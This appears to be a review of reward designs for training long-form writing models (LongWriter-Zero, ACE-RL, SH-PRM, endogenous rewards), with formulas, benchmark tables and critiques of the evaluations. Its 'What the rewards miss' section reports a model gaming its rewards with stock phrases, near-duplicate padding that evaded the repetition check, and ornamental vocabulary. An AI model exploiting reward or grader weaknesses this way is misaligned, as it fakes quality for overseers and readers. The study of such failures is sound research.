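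Training started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and used real requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The reasoning model QwQ-32B filtered these to keep only requests that call for long, high-quality writing. At each step, the student wrote 32 texts of up to 14,000 tokens for each of 32 requests. Every text received three rewards.

**Length.** QwQ-32B predicts a suitable range of words for each request, from $L_{\text{low}}$ to $L_{\text{up}}$. If the user states a length, the range is 10% either side of it. A text of $l$ words earns

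$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{low}} \le l \le L_{\text{up}} \\ \dfrac{l}{L_{\text{low}}} & \text{if } l < L_{\text{low}} \\ \dfrac{L_{\text{max}} - l}{L_{\text{max}} - L_{\text{up}}} & \text{if } l > L_{\text{up}} \end{cases}$$

where $L_{\text{max}}$ is the length at which the reward reaches 0. A request for 10,000 words gives a range of 9,000 to 11,000, so a text of 2,000 words earns 0.22 and one of 4,500 words earns 0.5. LongBench-Write's formula would give the 2,000-word text nothing. Here every extra word raises the reward, which matters for a model that starts out far too short.

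**Writing quality.** Wu and colleagues trained a reward model, based on Qwen2.5-72B, on pairs of texts that people had labelled as better and worse. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

so the gap between two scores stands for the chance that a person would prefer the first text. A gap of 2 means 88%.

The format reward requires the output to contain exactly one block of reasoning and one answer. It also penalizes repeated content, since a model could otherwise reach any length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

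The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each text with the others written for the same request. If text $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Three texts with length rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 have advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training makes texts like the first more probable and texts like the last less probable. Wu and colleagues compute the advantage separately for each reward and average the three, which keeps a reward with a wide numerical range from dominating the average.

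The set-up limits output to 14,000 tokens, including the reasoning. That is about 9,100 words at about 1.5 tokens per word, so training could hardly ever reward a text of 10,000 words.

### Which part of LongWriter-Zero did the work

Wu and colleagues trained three versions. One answers directly, one reasons first, and one reasons first and was also pretrained on an extra 30 billion tokens of text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on LongWriter-6k and ordinary writing examples.

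They tested them on WritingBench and on Arena-Write, a new set of 100 writing requests where a model judge compares each answer with those of six strong models. These comparisons give an Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench (1–10) | Arena-Write Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.08 | 964 |
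| Supervised fine-tuning after extra pretraining | not reported | 971 |
| Rewards, answering directly | 8.04 | 668 |
| Rewards, reasoning first | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| Rewards, reasoning first, after extra pretraining | 8.69 | 1,447 |

The supervised models scored close to GPT-4o, which wrote LongWriter-6k and has a rating of 947 on the same test. Extra pretraining changed their ratings by only seven points, but it raised the rating of the model trained on rewards by 226. Both results are consistent with the argument that the training data limited how well the supervised models could do.

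But the reward-trained version that answered directly scored 668 in the table, well below the supervised model, and would beat it only about 15% of the time. Reward training outperformed supervised training only when the model also reasoned before writing. LongWriter-6k contains no reasoning, so the supervised models presumably didn't reason first, and the comparison mixes the effects of reward training and reasoning. A supervised model trained on plans as well as texts would have made a fairer comparison. On WritingBench, the supervised model and the two reward-trained versions without extra pretraining score within 0.08 points of one another.

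The Arena-Write judge may also be biased, because it was Qwen2.5-72B, the model on which the writing reward was built, and may favor the same kinds of writing as the reward. But LongWriter-Zero also did well with other judges. When GPT-4.1 judged responses to about 200 real requests, LongWriter-Zero won more than 62% of comparisons against each of six strong models, counting a tie as half a win. Three human annotators also preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 and to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, though with more ties. On LongBench-Write it scored 86.3, two points above LongWriter-9B with preference training, a model less than a third of its size.

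### Whether it needs no synthetic data

The paper says that the method works "without relying on any annotated or synthetic data". That isn't quite right for the best version.

Reasoning written by the earlier, reasoning-first version made up 1% of the extra pretraining text. That is 300 million of the 30 billion tokens, about six times as much text as all the responses in LongWriter-6k, though some of it may be repeated because Wu and colleagues upsampled their sources. They included the reasoning text to improve the model's reasoning and to teach it the output format early. This may also be why extra pretraining did so little for the supervised models, which had no use for a reasoning format.

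The method also involved some annotation. People labelled the preference pairs used for the writing reward, and QwQ-32B chose the requests and set the target lengths.

The claim holds in a narrower sense for the version rated 1,221, since none of its targets were model-written responses. The other 99% of the extra text was not made for this purpose. Chinese novels made up 40% of the total, English books 30% and Chinese non-fiction 15%. The last 226 points probably came mainly from human writing rather than from a stronger model. Oddly, literature and art remained the model's weakest subject on WritingBench.

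### Checklists as rewards

*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rewards a text for meeting the needs of the particular request rather than for general writing quality. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters writes a checklist of five or six requirements for each of 32,000 requests, some stated by the user and some only implied. For a request to plan the disks in a home server, the checklist includes protecting against data loss and leaving room to expand.

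During training, the small model Qwen3-8B marks each item as fully met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the average is the content reward. A length reward makes up the other half:

$$R_L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta \le 0.2 \\ e^{-0.5(\delta - 0.2)} & \text{if } \delta > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the actual and requested lengths, divided by the requested length. This is a weak push. A text of half the requested length still earns 0.86, and an empty one would earn 0.67. The requests averaged 2,269 words and no output could exceed 8,192 tokens, so the experiment concerns medium-length writing more than 10,000-word texts.

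The table gives scores on WritingBench, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Starting model | No further training | Fine-tuned on LongWriter-6k | Rewards from a general judge | Rewards from checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.6 | 51.3 | 61.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.1 | 56.3 | 70.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.1 | 70.3 | 78.6 |

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on checklists scored 75.68 on WritingBench, while a seven-billion-parameter model trained on LongWriter-6k scored 62.11. The gap was smaller on Arena-Write, where the small model won 47.8% of its comparisons and the larger one won 41.9%. WritingBench scores each text against about five criteria written for that request, so checklist training resembles the test. The model that wrote the checklists was also the judge on Arena-Write.

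The general judge in the fourth column was also Qwen3-8B, so the checklist's better results come from the questions the judge was given. Chen and colleagues found that the judge's overall scores for different texts on the same request were close together, while the checklist scores were more spread out. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so when all 32 texts score between 7.9 and 8.1, tiny and possibly random differences turn into large advantages.

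The same paper scored LongWriter-Zero at 80.3 on WritingBench, behind a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 (83.2) and the large Qwen3 model in reasoning mode (81.5). Wu and colleagues had placed their model ahead of the R1 version available to them and just ahead of the same Qwen3 model. Any lead LongWriter-Zero had over the strongest models of 2025 was therefore small.

### Rewarding one paragraph at a time

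All these rewards judge a finished text. If a report has nineteen good paragraphs and one bad one, it gets a slightly low score, and training makes all twenty paragraphs slightly less likely. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, published in November, write the signal that reaches paragraph $t$ as

$$r_t + \sum_{k \ne t} r_k$$

where $r_t$ is the paragraph's own reward and the sum is the reward of all the others. If paragraph rewards vary independently and by the same amount, a paragraph's own quality accounts for only a twentieth of the variation in its signal in a text of twenty.

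Their method, SH-PRM, removes the sum by scoring one paragraph at a time. The model gets a request, an outline and the text so far, and writes eight versions of the next paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each from 0 to 5 for following the outline, fitting the preceding text, and addressing the request. GRPO then compares the eight versions, so the reward depends only on the quality of that paragraph. The training requests were 6,163 research topics that a model developed from Wikipedia subjects.

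The scores below are from DeepResearch Bench, which tests long research reports, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Untrained | Best of eight attempts | Reward for whole document | Paragraph reward, one overall score | Paragraph reward, three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 34.80 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 35.92 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 26.85 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

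Rewarding paragraphs instead of whole documents helped in every case, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. For Qwen3-32B, this added 0.45 points, and splitting the score into three parts added another 2.36. Human annotators ranked the outputs of three versions from best to worst, and the average rank was 1.84 for paragraph rewards, 2.41 for whole-document rewards and 2.72 for the untrained model.

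Xu and colleagues also report that whole-document training collapsed around step 80 unless they added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that with the penalty it soon stopped improving. Paragraph training took longer per step but reached the target in 4.4 hours, compared with more than 5.6 hours for whole-document training.

Smaller units aren't always better. With Qwen3-8B, results improved as the number of segments rose from two to six, then fell at eight and ten. A paragraph reward is also based only on the text so far, so a paragraph that introduces a clue can score well even if the story never returns to it.

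Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. Xu and colleagues argue that any bias would affect every version equally, but a model trained on a judge's scores can learn that judge's preferences, which would give it an advantage over the untrained model. The ranking was the same with a Qwen model as judge, and human judges also agreed with it, so the order is probably right even if the margins are inflated.

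### What the rewards miss

Supervised data limits a student to what its teacher can write, and rewards limit it to what the judge can tell apart. That is a looser limit, because it is often easier to recognize good writing than to produce it. But model judges of long texts agree with human experts only a little more often than chance, and a student under training actively finds their weak spots. Wu and colleagues saw LongWriter-Zero do this in several ways:

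- It occasionally opened a text with a stock phrase such as "Early morning", which the writing reward scored well.
- It sometimes reached the required length by inserting earlier passages with slight changes, which got past the repetition check.
- At times it added sophisticated-sounding words where they had no purpose, because the reward model had a mild bias towards them.

Adding stronger checks reduced the most common tricks but did not eliminate them. These tricks closely resemble the habits that student models inherit from teachers, although they did not come from a teacher's writing.

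One response is to do without a judge. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang and colleagues reward a model for writing tokens that it considers probable. Taken alone, this pushes the model towards the most predictable wording. They therefore add a bonus for tokens that became more probable when the model was fine-tuned on good writing:

$$r = \log P_s + k\,(1-P_s)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{P_s}{P_b}$$

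where $P_s$ and $P_b$ are the token's probabilities after and before that fine-tuning, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are constants. A token at 99% gets almost no bonus. One that rose from 5% to 20% gets a large one.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, LongWriter-8B's score on LongBench-Write rose from 76.5 to 80.2 with the plain confidence reward and to 82.6 with the bonus. The plain reward raised the score even though, by Wang and colleagues' analysis, it makes writing more templated, so the benchmark would not have revealed that problem. Because the "good writing" was half of LongWriter-6k, the bonus favors text that resembles GPT-4o's prose.

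Factual accuracy is the largest gap in these rewards. Wu and colleagues state that their writing reward does not try to cover fine-grained factuality. The checklists check whether a text addresses a point, and the paragraph scores rate fit and relevance, so a fluent paragraph with the wrong date for a battle can satisfy both. If confident detail also earns higher scores, training on these rewards could make invented detail more common. The main results of these studies are quality scores and preferences, which do not measure how often the models make false statements.

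LongForge's audit could in principle supply the missing reward for texts based on documents, but it would require far more computation. *LongWriter-Zero* trained for 150 steps with about 1,000 texts in each. At 480 calls to check one text of 5,000 words, auditing them all would take more than 70 million calls.
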